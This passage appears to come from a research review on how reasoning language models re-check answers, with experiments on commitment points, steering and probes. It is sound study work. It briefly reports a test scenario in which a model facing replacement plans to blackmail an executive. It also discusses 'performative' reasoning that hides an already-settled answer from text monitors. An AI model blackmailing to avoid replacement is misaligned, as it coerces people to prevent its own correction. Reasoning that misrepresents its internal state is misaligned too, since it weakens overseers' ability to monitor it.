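Kang and colleagues' method also misses every check that a model makes before its first answer. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used language models to label the steps in 1,260 traces and the links between them. On average, a trace contained 19.1 checks of individual steps and 6.1 checks of a whole solution. When a model explicitly contradicted an earlier step, the new version was more likely to be correct than the old one, and more likely to contribute to a right final answer. The automatic labels are imperfect, particularly for the links, but the difference in frequency between the two kinds of check is large. Much of a model's useful checking may happen before it states an answer.

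### What training on re-checks teaches

If re-checks rarely change an answer, it is unclear why models should learn anything from traces full of them. To test whether they do, Kang and colleagues fine-tuned models on the same kind of trace with different numbers of re-checks. They started with correct traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B in which the right answer appeared more than six times. They made six versions of each trace, cut at the first stated answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. They then added the end-of-thinking token to each version and let the original model write the final response. That response contradicted the answer at the cut in fewer than 0.5% of cases.

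This produced six training sets of 28 million tokens each. Because longer traces use more tokens, the set cut at the first answer covered 6,754 problems, while the set cut at the sixth covered only 3,405. The researchers fine-tuned Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each set.

| Source of the traces | Accuracy gain, sixth-answer set over first-answer set | Part from better first answers | Part from later re-checks |
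|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.05 points | 3.75 | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.8 points | 2.65 | 1.15 |

Models trained on more re-checks wrote many more of their own. With the Qwen3-8B data, this added about 5,600 tokens per trace. But most of the improvement was already in the first answer, which took no more tokens to reach than before.

Adding examples of successful corrections didn't help either. The researchers took 6,000 problems for which they had one trace containing a correction and another containing only confirmations. They trained models on one trace per problem, varying the share of correcting traces from 0% to 100%. The models' chance of following a wrong answer with a right one stayed between 5.0% and 5.9% for Llama and between 3.6% and 4.6% for Qwen, with no upward trend. The researchers also compared two models before and after reinforcement learning and found an effect similar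 to that in the first experiment. First answers improved by 4.6 and 7.7 points, while the contribution of re-checks rose by only 0.3 and 0.1.

Kang and colleagues suggest that training on re-checks improves a model's first attempt by exposing it to several ways to solve the same problem. The model might instead learn to check individual steps on the way to its first answer, and any benefit from this would also appear in the experiment as a better first answer. In either case, re-checks can be useful as training data even if they have little effect when the trained model writes them.

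### The commitment point

Stated answers don't show when a model settled on its conclusion, because it may be able to give an answer long before writing it down, as Boppana and colleagues found on easy questions. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for that moment by cutting traces short:

1. They cut the trace after each sentence in turn.
2. After each cut, they added the end-of-thinking token and the words "Therefore, the final answer is", which forced the model to answer at once.
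3. They recorded the answer and the model's confidence in it, measured as the probability of the answer's first token.

Here is an invented example in which a model works out 17 × 24 and makes a mistake on the way.

| Last sentence before the cut | Forced answer | Confidence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (no reasoning) | 428 | 0.20 | |
| 17 × 20 = 340. | 428 | 0.25 | +0.05 |
| 17 × 4 = 58, so the total is 398. | 398 | 0.62 | +0.37 |
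| Wait, 17 × 4 isn't 58. | 398 | 0.30 | −0.32 |
| It's 68, so the total is 408. | 408 | 0.97 | +0.67 |
| Wait, let me do it the other way. | 408 | 0.96 | −0.01 |
| 240 + 168 = 408, so that's right. | 408 | 0.98 | +0.02 |

The commitment point is the step after which the model, when forced to answer, gives its final answer with high confidence. If $p_i$ is the confidence after sentence $i$, Scalena and colleagues place the point at the largest rise:

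$$i^* = \arg\max_i \,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

In the example, this is the sentence that gives 408. A forced answer counts as a real guess if its confidence is above the midpoint between the first and last values, which is 0.59 here. The model therefore guessed 398 before it gave 408 as its answer.

In real traces, confidence usually rises abruptly. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Where this rise occurred depended mainly on the model. Gemma 4 (the 26-billion-parameter version) often reached the commitment point after 13% to 23% of its tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. In every trace the researchers analysed, confidence stayed above the halfway level after that point.

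Models did revise their answers before the commitment point. On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b's traces with at least one wrong guess were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer. Different traces for the same problem tended to contain the same wrong guesses, so the guesses were probably not random.

These results don't contradict those of Kang and colleagues. In the example, their method counts the change from 398 to 408 as a correction, but the change also comes before the commitment point. A correction that produces the final answer will normally come before that point, because the point marks where the final answer arrives.

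### How much depends on the definition

Other definitions of the point assume even more of the result. *Drop the Act* (2026) places it at the first step where the model would answer correctly if forced to answer, and calls every later step performative. If the model then lost the right answer and recovered it through a re-check, this definition would still class the re-check as performative.

*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that, in five models, 41% to 52% of tokens come after the first step where a trial answer matches the final one. But the model can switch to a different answer after that step and later return. Identifying the step requires knowing the final answer, so it can't be done while the model is still working.

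A single forced answer is also a noisy measurement. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced Qwen3 models to answer after every sentence of their reasoning. On multiple-choice and numerical questions, the answer briefly changed and then reverted about three times per trace. Qwen3-4B's answer changed in only 32% of queries, and the model wrote about 760 more tokens after the last change. The 32% presumably leaves out most of the brief reversals. It also averages in tasks where the model only had to choose a software tool, and on those the answer hardly ever changed.

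Models do not always settle on an answer early. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) examines arithmetic that models write out step by step, and counts an answer as settled only if every later forced answer is also correct. Across the conditions tested, at most 18.8% of traces had settled by the halfway point, and at most 44.4% had settled by 80% of the way through. These percentages are of all traces, including those that ended in wrong answers, which can never count as settled. Even so, a model that writes out its calculations may need nearly all of the steps.

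Scalena and colleagues' choice of traces also affects their result. They excluded problems the model could solve without reasoning, and kept only traces in which reasoning raised confidence in the correct answer by at least 0.5. The first filter removes easy problems on which the whole trace may be redundant, so the result probably understates how much text is unnecessary. The second removes most traces that ended in a wrong answer, including any in which a late re-check changed a right answer to a wrong one. The finding that nothing important happens after the commitment point is therefore based mostly on traces that ended in a correct answer.

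### What the remaining text does

Scalena and colleagues also changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces for AIME 2025 problems, adding or subtracting up to 5, and then forced the model to answer. In one condition, they kept only the text up to the commitment point and changed numbers in that text. In the other, they kept the whole trace and changed only numbers after the commitment point.

| Share of numbers corrupted | Answer survives, corruption before the point | Answer survives, corruption after the point |
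|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The text before the point clearly matters more for producing the answer, but the comparison is uneven. When the researchers corrupted the later text, the model could still use the intact solution, but when they corrupted the solution, they also removed the later text that might have repaired it.

Corrupting half of the numbers in the later text changed 28% of the answers, so that text had some effect. This doesn't show that the re-checks were useful, because the end of a trace often restates the answer and the model may have copied a corrupted version.

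A better test would introduce an error and let the model continue. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, did something close to this with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. At 90 places where the model would have answered correctly, they inserted a claim that began "Wait, I made an error earlier" and gave a wrong number as the right answer. When they forced an immediate answer, 32.2% of the answers were correct and 64.4% repeated the inserted number. When they let the model continue, 93.6% of its final answers were correct, compared with 94.4% without the insertion.

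The later reasoning undid nearly all of the damage, although a wrong number with no working behind it is probably easier to reject than a real mistake. So a re-check that changes nothing in an ordinary trace might still have changed the answer if there had been an error. Cutting off the trace shows that the model would have given the same answer without the re-check, but not whether the re-check would have corrected a wrong answer.

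### "Wait" before and after the answer settles

Scalena and colleagues looked for doubt markers such as "wait", "but" and "check" among the first three words of each sentence, and found them about as often after the commitment point, when the answer has settled, as before it. For example, roughly 12% of Qwen3-14B's sentences began with "but" both before and after that point. These words should have become rarer after it if they reflected an open question, so a reader can't tell from the word alone whether the model might still change its answer.

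In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) cut reasoning traces at intervals and measured the probability of the correct answer at each cut. This probability usually rose in one sudden jump. A "wait" before the jump tended to introduce a new idea or an objection, as in "Wait, but in this case", while one after it tended to introduce a final check, as in "Wait, but let me double-check".

They compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B with s1.1-32B, a successor to s1-32B. Both models have the same base model, but s1.1-32B was trained on about 1,000 examples rather than the DeepSeek model's 800,000. Before the jump, s1.1-32B wrote "wait" about 1.5 times as often. But a "wait" from the DeepSeek model was about four times as likely to be followed, within 384 tokens, by a rise of more than 80% in the probability of the right answer. After the jump, the two models used the word about equally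 often. The smaller training set seems to have taught s1.1-32B to write "wait" but not to recognize as well when changing direction would help.

Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison doesn't show that "wait" caused the jumps. They sorted each "wait" by its position relative to the jump, so every "wait" in the first group was bound to have a jump somewhere after it. The word may also appear when the model is already about to find the solution.

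A blocking experiment points in the same direction. For each model, the researchers blocked five words that were more likely to open a paragraph in wrong traces than in right ones. Blocking "wait", "alternatively", "but", "in" and "if" in the DeepSeek model lowered its average accuracy on three benchmarks from 81.0% to 77.3%. In s1.1-32B, where the list was similar and also included "wait", accuracy rose slightly, from 70.2% to 71.2%. However, "in" and "if" don't express doubt, and the block applied throughout the trace. Testing whether an early "wait" matters more than a late one would require blocking the word separately before and after the jump.

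### When rare corrections justify routine checks

A re-check that rarely changes the answer can still be useful, because most of the answers it checks may already be right. Its value depends on how often it corrects wrong answers, how often it replaces right answers with wrong ones, and how much extra computation it takes.

A re-check changes expected accuracy by $\Delta = (1-p)f - pg$, where $p$ is the accuracy beforehand, $f$ is the share of wrong answers it fixes, and $g$ is the share of right answers it spoils. The same formula applies to a second attempt. If a right answer is worth $V$ more than a wrong one and the re-check uses resources worth $c$, the expected benefit is $V\Delta - c$.

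Suppose a model answers 1,000 problems and gets 900 right. One re-check per problem fixes 30% of the wrong answers and spoils 1% of the right ones. A second re-check fixes only 5% of the remaining errors, because these are the ones that the first re-check missed. (All of these numbers are invented.)

| | First re-check | Second re-check |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answers beforehand** | 900 | 921 |
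| **Wrong answers fixed** | 30 | 4 |
| **Right answers spoiled** | 9 | 9 |
| **Net change** | +21 | −5 |
| **Re-checks that change nothing** | 96% | 99% |

If each re-check costs one cent, the first round costs $10 and adds 21 right answers, at about 48 cents each. That is worth it if a wrong answer would cost a dollar, but not if it would cost ten cents. The second round would make the results worse even if it were free. Counting confirmations would make both rounds look almost entirely redundant, so it can't show which one is worth running.

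Zhou and colleagues measured how often further reasoning turns a right answer into a wrong one. They had the 1.5B model continue four times from each of 379 places in its traces where a forced answer was correct. Because every answer started out right, accuracy could only fall, and it fell by 3.6 points on average. All four continuations kept the right answer in 348 of the 379 places, so most of the losses came from a few problems.

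In ordinary use, a model also has wrong or unfinished answers to improve. Among traces still running after 2,048 tokens, further reasoning up to 4,096 tokens raised accuracy by 8.5 points for the 1.5B model and by 20.0 points for a 7B model from the same family. Some of this gain came from traces reaching a first answer rather than re-checking one. Average accuracy among unfinished traces fell over the same range only because traces on easier problems finished first and dropped out of the average.

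Zhou and colleagues also calculated how much accuracy a perfect stopping rule could add. Using the answer key, they stopped each trace at its best point, which raised accuracy from 77.3% to 79.1% for the 1.5B model and from 77.5% to 80.0% for the 7B model. It also saved 39% of the tokens. None of the 44 practical rules they tried on the 1.5B model improved accuracy while using fewer tokens. For these models, unnecessary reasoning therefore mainly wastes computation, since it seldom changes a right answer.

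## Altering single steps and the internal states behind them

Researchers have changed the numbers in individual steps to test whether a re-check would correct a wrong answer, which cutting off a trace doesn't show. In some cases, the model writes out a correct check but still gives the wrong answer that follows from the altered step. Yet when researchers replace a sentence and let the model continue, sentences that express doubt are among the most influential in the trace. Researchers have also found activation patterns inside the model that precede "Wait", and strengthening or weakening some of these makes the model re-check more or less.

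### Testing a step in two contexts

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, introduced the True-Thinking Score, which measures how much a single step, defined as one sentence, affects the answer. To test a step, they shift its numbers by up to 3, or delete the sentence if it has none. They then add the words "The final result is" and record the probability the model assigns to the answer it gave after its full, unaltered trace.

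Altering only the step under test would miss many useful re-checks. In the 17 × 24 example, both calculations give 408. If a researcher alters the second, the model can still take 408 from the first. The second calculation then looks useless, even if the model would have relied on it if the first had been wrong. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeat the test after altering the numbers in all the earlier steps.

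Let $S_1(c)$ be the probability of the original answer when step $s$ is intact, and $S_0(c)$ the probability when it is altered. The earlier steps are intact when $c = 1$ and altered when $c = 0$. The score is

$$\text{TTS}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(|S_1(1) - S_0(1)| + |S_1(0) - S_0(0)|\Big)$$

The first difference is large when the answer needs both this step and the earlier ones, and the second is large when this step is enough to produce the answer without them. The formula ignores the sign of each difference, so a step that misleads the model can score as high as one that helps it.

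Suppose two models both write "Wait, 24 × 10 = 240 and 24 × 7 = 168, which also makes 408." Model A uses this check and model B ignores it. (The probabilities are invented.)

| | Earlier steps | Probability of 408, check intact | Probability of 408, check altered | Difference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | Intact | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.04 | |
| | Altered | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
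| **Model B** | Intact | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 | |
| | Altered | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The two models look almost the same when the earlier steps are intact. Only altering those steps shows that model A would have recovered from a mistake.

The averaging also limits the score of a re-check that matters only when the earlier working is wrong. Its first difference is zero, so it can't score above 0.5 however well it works.

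### Checks that the model ignores

Most steps score very low. On AIME problems from 2020 to 2024, the average for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was about 0.03. Only 6.4% of its steps scored above 0.3, and 2.3% scored above 0.7. The 6.4% figure is more relevant to doubt because the higher threshold excludes every re-check that serves purely as a backup. Zhao and colleagues found low scores for explicit calculations as well as for remarks and restatements. Changing the numbers in those calculations often did not change the answer.

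About 12% of this model's self-verification steps scored below 0.005, as did 21% of those from a 1.5-billion-parameter NVIDIA Nemotron model. In one trace, a model calculated that an octagon's side was 4.14 inches. It then wrote "Wait, but let me compute" and repeated the last calculation with more decimal places, getting 4.14 again. Altering this check had almost no effect on the answer, whether or not the earlier steps were intact, and Zhao and colleagues call such steps decorative.

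These percentages don't show that self-checks are more decorative than other steps. The average score is 0.03, so a large share of ordinary steps probably also score below 0.005. A low score also doesn't prove that the model failed to process the check. When a researcher alters every earlier number, a correct check contradicts all the working before it, and the model may register the contradiction but still follow the altered working.

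### Letting the model write a different sentence

A forced answer captures only what a sentence contributes immediately. "Wait, I should check that" contains no result, so any benefit has to come from what the model writes next. To measure this, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, resampled traces one sentence at a time:

1. They cut the trace just before a sentence and had the model continue from there 100 times.
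2. They kept the continuations that opened with a sentence of clearly different meaning, as judged by an automatic measure of similarity.
3. They compared the final answers with those from 100 continuations that kept the original sentence.

A sentence's importance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of answers. If $P(a)$ is the share of continuations that give answer $a$ without the sentence, and $Q(a)$ is the share with it, the importance is

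$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_a P(a)\log\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

If the sentence has no effect on the answers, its importance is zero. If it raises the share of right answers from 40% to 80%, and the wrong answers are all identical, its importance is about 0.38.

The researchers tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on ten competition problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, using one correct and one incorrect trace for each. A language model sorted the sentences by function. Sentences that planned, expressed confusion, re-evaluated earlier work or backtracked were more important than those that calculated or recalled facts. Sentences that verified earlier steps, which the researchers counted separately, were less important. Planning and uncertainty sentences were also more important in a distilled Llama model.

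One problem asks how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. The model was on course to answer 20, counting four binary digits for each 6, but the answer is 19 because the first 6 becomes 110 with no leading zero. The chance of a right final answer fell from the sixth sentence to the twelfth, where the model started to re-check its answer. It jumped at the thirteenth, where the model began converting the number to decimal. Forced answers did not show this jump, because the model had not yet calculated anything new.

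Doubt can also cause checking that fixes nothing. In another trace, a model counted how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers from 1 to 488. It missed one 4, got 89, and wrote "Wait, that seems quite a large difference." This sentence made each of five later checking or doubting sentences 25 to 32 percentage points more likely, but the model's final answer was still wrong.

Bogdan and colleagues also blocked attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier text. They prevented all later tokens from attending to one sentence and measured how those tokens' probabilities changed. In the binary-digits trace, blocking the sentence that announced the re-check had an especially strong effect on two later sentences, one stating that 20 and 19 conflicted and the other explaining why. So the later reasoning drew on the expressed doubt. The results of blocking and resampling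 were positively correlated in 19 of the 20 traces, though the average correlation was only 0.20. Some disagreement is expected, because blocking measures a sentence's direct effect on later text, while resampling also includes indirect effects.

### Why the two methods disagree

Bogdan and colleagues rank expressions of doubt among the most important sentences, while Zhao and colleagues find that nearly all sentences matter little and that some self-checks are decorative. Much of this conflict comes from whether the model has to answer immediately or can keep reasoning. When Bogdan and colleagues forced immediate answers in their own traces, calculations became the most important category. Planning and uncertainty ranked first only when the model could continue. Zhao and colleagues' True-Thinking Score also relies on immediate answers, so a sentence that only starts a useful re-check scores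 low.

Which part of the trace is tested also matters. Bogdan and colleagues left out everything after the point where more than 98% of continuations agreed on the answer, whereas Zhao and colleagues scored steps throughout the trace. On checks that redo a calculation, such as the octagon example, the two papers are closer than their main findings suggest, since verification sentences were also relatively unimportant under resampling.

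Resampling doesn't isolate the effect of doubt. When Bogdan and colleagues resampled an uncertainty sentence, the model usually wrote another uncertainty sentence in its place. The comparison is therefore often between two doubts, so a high score may mean that it matters which doubt the model expresses. The study also used only ten problems, so the ranking of categories could depend on the choice of problems.

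A removed sentence can reappear later in the trace, which would make a necessary re-check look unimportant. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resampled repeatedly until an idea stayed out of the rest of the trace. They used a fictional scenario where a model about to be replaced can blackmail an executive. All types of sentence looked about equally important after a single resampling, but sentences that planned the blackmail stood out once the researchers kept each idea out completely. No one has yet reported the same test for "Wait" in mathematics.

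Macar and colleagues also inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, including expressions of doubt and calls for a pause. Sentences they wrote or borrowed from other traces hardly changed how often the model chose blackmail. Sentences the model had produced when resampled at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. This suggests that inserting a stock "Wait" can understate the effect of the model's own doubt. The pattern did not clearly hold in mathematics, where the model continued unaffected after 9.2% of handwritten sentences and 32.3% of its own.

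### Features that come before "wait"

Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, studied what happens inside a model just before it writes "wait". They used a crosscoder, a tool that breaks down the activations of two related models into a shared list of simpler patterns, called features. The crosscoder found 32,768 features in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and the base model from which DeepSeek-AI fine-tuned it.

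To find the features that affect "wait", they estimated how its probability would change if each feature were absent:

$$m_j = M - M_{f_j \leftarrow 0}$$

Here $M$ is the total probability that the next token is some form of "wait", and $M_{f_j \leftarrow 0}$ is the same probability with feature $j$ set to zero. If the probability is 0.30 normally and 0.22 without the feature, the feature contributes 0.08. The researchers averaged each feature's contribution over 620 traces cut just before the first "wait". They kept the 50 features that raised the probability most and the 50 that lowered it most.

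They then strengthened or weakened each feature while the model worked on a single problem, which was to find three prime numbers that add up to 100. They began just before the first "wait" and let the model write up to 200 tokens. Their published examples show four kinds of change:

- **Restarting:** The model went back to the original problem to try another approach.
- **Recalling:** It claimed to remember something unrelated, such as a news story.
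- **Doubting:** It wrote "I don't know" again and again.
- **Double-checking:** Strengthening one feature made the model conclude, and weakening the same feature made it ask whether there was another possibility.

Three of the four features behind these examples normally make "wait" less likely. Many of the features that make it more likely only produced strings like "WaitWait" when strengthened. Writing "wait" and changing the course of the reasoning therefore seem to depend on partly different features.

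The changes did not clearly improve the model's answers. Troitskii and colleagues strengthened four features, one at a time, over the first 100 tokens of responses to 100 MATH-500 problems. The model had originally solved 81 of them. It solved 84, 81 and 79 with three of the features, and 61 with the fourth, the only one that normally makes "wait" more likely. Responses became 21% to 45% longer at the median.

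### Turning re-checks up and down

A simpler method, called steering, uses one direction in the model's activations. Researchers average the activations where a behaviour occurs, subtract an average taken elsewhere, and add a multiple of the difference while the model writes:

$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{behaviour}} - \bar{a}_{\text{elsewhere}}, \qquad a' = a + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ should make the behaviour more common, and a negative one should make it rarer.

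In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for backtracking and for expressing uncertainty in three distilled models. A language model labelled these behaviours in traces for 500 varied tasks. On 50 new tasks, adding a direction made its behaviour more common, and subtracting it made the behaviour rarer. The researchers measured how much of the text showed each behaviour, not how often the answers were right.

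*From Emergence to Control* also measured accuracy. It compared activations at the token just before "wait" with activations at the same kind of token, such as a full stop, where no "wait" followed within 100 tokens. Its version of steering amplifies or shrinks the part of the activation that already lies along the resulting direction. The table gives accuracy, with the average number of tokens in brackets. The last column is for budget forcing.

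| Distilled model | Benchmark | Normal | Re-checking turned up | Re-checking turned down | "Wait" inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | MATH-500 | 84.1% (4,755) | 87.4% (9,458) | 83.2% (3,716) | 85.5% (10,122) |
| | AIME 2024 | 29.2% (6,118) | 33.5% (8,132) | 27.3% (5,229) | 30.0% (8,986) |
| Qwen-7B | MATH-500 | 92.7% (3,585) | 93.5% (8,959) | 91.2% (2,439) | 93.1% (7,111) |
| | AIME 2024 | 55.8% (4,558) | 58.2% (5,684) | 52.9% (3,319) | 54.5% (9,629) |

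Turning re-checking down shortened responses by 15% to 32% and lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 2.9 points. (The paper's text describes length reductions of more than 50%, which its own results don't support.) Turning it up raised accuracy by 0.8 to 4.3 points but made responses 25% to 150% longer. This suggests that re-checking helps somewhat but often takes many more tokens. On MATH-500, the 7B model used two and a half times as many tokens and gained less than one point of accuracy.

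*Reflection Steering* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Turning reflection down cut thinking tokens by 21% to 23% on three tests, while changes in accuracy ranged from +0.1 to −1.5 points.

Steering internal states also raised accuracy in base models. On MATH-500, it took Qwen2.5-7B from 44.8% to 56.8%, while inserting "wait" raised accuracy only to 46.0% and used about 1,300 more tokens than steering. As with the zero-RL gains, some of the improvement may come from a more suitable format rather than from re-checking.

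Zhao and colleagues tested whether steering could make a model use a self-check it had ignored. They computed a steering direction from steps with very high and very low True-Thinking Scores. They then selected cases where the model had ignored a correct self-check after they altered the earlier working, so its accuracy on these cases started at zero. Steering along this direction while the model processed the check restored the right answer in about half of the cases at the most effective layer. The ignored checks evidently contained what the model needed to answer correctly.

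### The state behind the word

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found that the state leading to a re-check can form well before the word appears. They used the same distilled Llama model as Troitskii and colleagues. The most effective direction came from activations 8 to 13 tokens before the model backtracked, typically near the start of the preceding sentence.

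They could also compute this direction from the base model's activations. Adding it to the distilled model produced many more uses of "wait" and "hmm", but adding it to the base model produced none. The direction was therefore present before DeepSeek-AI fine-tuned the model on reasoning traces, and the fine-tuning seems to have connected it to backtracking.

When Ward and colleagues converted the direction into scores for output tokens, words like "wait" did not stand out, so the direction must raise the probability of "wait" indirectly, through later layers. The direction in *From Emergence to Control* was also very different from the model's internal representation of the token "wait". In that paper, a direction computed from science questions raised accuracy on mathematics problems.

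On this evidence, "Wait" can be the visible result of an internal change that alters the reasoning that follows, but the word itself may be replaceable. If a researcher blocks it, the internal state remains, and the model can start the same re-check with "Let me verify". That would explain why suppression often leaves re-checks and accuracy largely intact. Inserting "Wait" instead uses the word to produce a state in which the model re-checks. A direct test would increase re-checking while blocking "Wait" and its substitutes. If accuracy still rose, the benefit would not depend on those words.

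Calling the direction a "switch" is a simplification, because Ward and colleagues found that it was active across much of the text, even where the model did not backtrack, and that the model sometimes backtracked without it. They suspect that several such signals work together.

### Side effects of steering

Strong steering damages the text. Besides the strings of "WaitWait", Troitskii and colleagues got a digression about the US government in the middle of a problem about primes, and steering a whole response lowered its quality. In *From Emergence to Control*, accuracy peaked at a small positive steering strength and fell at higher ones. A drop in accuracy under steering can therefore come from this damage rather than from too many or too few re-checks.

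Disruption alone can produce the expected behaviour. When Ward and colleagues added random noise to the activations, the model wrote "Wait" more often while its text remained coherent. Their direction had a much larger effect, so noise doesn't fully account for the result, but any disturbance may make this model more likely to express doubt.

Zhao and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they steered models to disregard an altered step that had led to a wrong answer. On the MATH problems, their steering direction restored the distilled Llama model's right answer in 54.2% of cases, compared with 47.9% for a random vector of the same size. Random vectors were much less effective at the opposite task, making a model follow a step it had ignored. The evidence that steering can make a model follow a step is therefore more convincing than the evidence that it can selectively make a model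 disregard one.

Ward and colleagues measured backtracking mainly by counting "wait" and "hmm", so some of the increase may be in the words and not in actual backtracking. Steering also puts the model into states that it may never reach unaided, just as a handwritten sentence can be one the model would never write. Steering shows that a state can cause re-checks, but not how many ordinary re-checks the state causes. Most of these experiments used distilled models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, which learned "Wait" by imitation. The link between the word and the state could differ in models that had extensive reinforcement learning.

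## Whether expressed doubt matches internal confidence

Reasoning models express doubt more often when their internal confidence is low, but the match is loose, and some doubt appears in traces where a probe finds high confidence throughout. When researchers artificially lower a model's confidence, it re-checks its answers more often. Some unnecessary re-checks seem to come from a conflict between a model's quick internal guess and the answer it works out in writing.

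### Predicting the answer before the model states it

The most direct comparison of written doubt with an internal measure is *Reasoning Theater*. Boppana and colleagues studied DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on two multiple-choice tests. MMLU-Redux covers 57 academic subjects and mainly requires recall, while GPQA-Diamond is harder and requires several steps of reasoning. The researchers cut each trace at successive points and predicted the model's final choice in three ways:

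- An attention probe read the activations up to the cut. This kind of probe learns which tokens to weigh most heavily.
- A forced answer came from the model itself.
- A text-only monitor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the partial trace and named the option the model seemed to favour, or gave no prediction.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe for R1 was right 88.0% of the time, averaged over all positions in the trace. An ordinary probe that read one token at a time was right only 31.9% of the time, so information about the answer is easier to read from some tokens than from others.

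In one trace, R1 answered a multiple-choice question about the meaning of "New World Order". The probe gave one option over 90% probability before the reasoning began. R1 still wrote that it needed to "recall the term" and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence did not change. On a question about Python, by contrast, the probe reached 90% for one answer, then shifted to another when R1's reasoning took into account that the question specified Python 3.

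### Easy and hard questions

To compare the tests, Boppana and colleagues measured how quickly each method's accuracy rose over the trace. If $a_{\text{probe}}(t)$ and $a_{\text{monitor}}(t)$ are the two accuracies after a fraction $t$ of the trace, their performativity measure is the average difference in slope:

$$P = \text{mean}_t\,\big|a'_{\text{probe}}(t) - a'_{\text{monitor}}(t)\big|$$

They smoothed the curves and measured the slopes every 5% of the trace. Suppose the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 85% to 98% while the monitor's rises from 20% to 95%. The slopes are 0.13 and 0.75, so $P$ is 0.62. In this case, the probe could detect the answer at the start, but it appears only gradually in the text. If both accuracies rise steadily by 50 points, $P$ is zero, even if the monitor stays 20 points behind throughout.

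| Model and test | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

R1's reasoning was far more performative on the easier test. The difference was smaller for gpt-oss-120b, whose performativity score on the harder test was about half its score on the easier one.

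The researchers trained the probes only on MMLU-Redux, so the gap on GPQA-Diamond could look smaller because the probes worked less well there. But forced answers, which need no training, show the same pattern. A bigger concern is that the researchers instructed the monitor not to solve the question itself and to make a prediction only if the text clearly leaned towards an option. If a trace reviews four options before choosing, the monitor makes no prediction during the review, so part of the early gap comes from these instructions.

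Smaller models' answers were harder to predict early. On MMLU-Redux, the best probe's average accuracy was 55% for the distilled 1.5B model and 73% for the 32B one. A small model may need to reason through a question that R1 can answer from memory, which would make its text match its internal state more closely.

### Doubt in confident traces

In the same study, Boppana and colleagues tested doubt directly. They used Gemini to label each paragraph of a trace as backtracking, a realization, a reconsideration or none of these, and called the first three "inflections". They then separated out the traces in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. For R1 on MMLU-Redux, this was true of 215 of 522 traces.

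| Inflections per step, R1 on MMLU-Redux | Confident throughout | Other traces |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 0.015 | 0.033 |
| Realization | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| Backtracking | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| **Total** | **0.020** | **0.045** |

Inflections were a little over twice as frequent in the less confident traces. For gpt-oss-120b the ratio was slightly smaller, with rates of 0.053 and 0.096. This is evidence that expressed doubt is informative about internal confidence, but it is weaker than the claim in the paper's abstract that inflections occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief.

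R1's overall rate was 0.038 inflections per step, which, together with the two rates in the table, implies that about 85% of its inflections were in the less confident traces. But those traces also contained about 72% of the steps, so doubt was only moderately concentrated there. A trace also didn't need a large shift in belief to count as less confident, since a single dip to 89% or steady confidence of 85% was enough.

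The researchers told Gemini to flag only "genuine course changes", so it should have skipped a "Wait" that didn't change the reasoning. Such doubt words could be common in confident traces without affecting these rates.

Expressions of doubt also did not reliably coincide with changes in belief. Boppana and colleagues checked for inflections within ten steps of a shift of at least 20 points in the leading option's probability. On MMLU-Redux, R1 was twice as likely to reconsider after a shift as in stretches without one, but GPQA-Diamond showed no such pattern. For gpt-oss-120b, reconsiderations followed 59% of shifts on MMLU-Redux and appeared in 35% of stretches without a shift, while on GPQA-Diamond the relationship was reversed. Changing the window or the threshold changed the results substantially. A reconsideration therefore gives some information about the trace as a whole, but it is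 not reliable evidence that the model's belief has just changed or is about to.

Expressed doubt also matches internal confidence only weakly in ordinary answers to factual questions. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) compares how decisively a model words a claim with how often it contradicts that claim when asked again. A perfect match scores 1, and wording unrelated to confidence scores 0.5. The best current models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

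### What a successful probe shows

If a probe can predict a model's final answer from its activations, those activations contain information about the answer. But the answer may not be fixed yet, and the model's later reasoning may still be able to change it.

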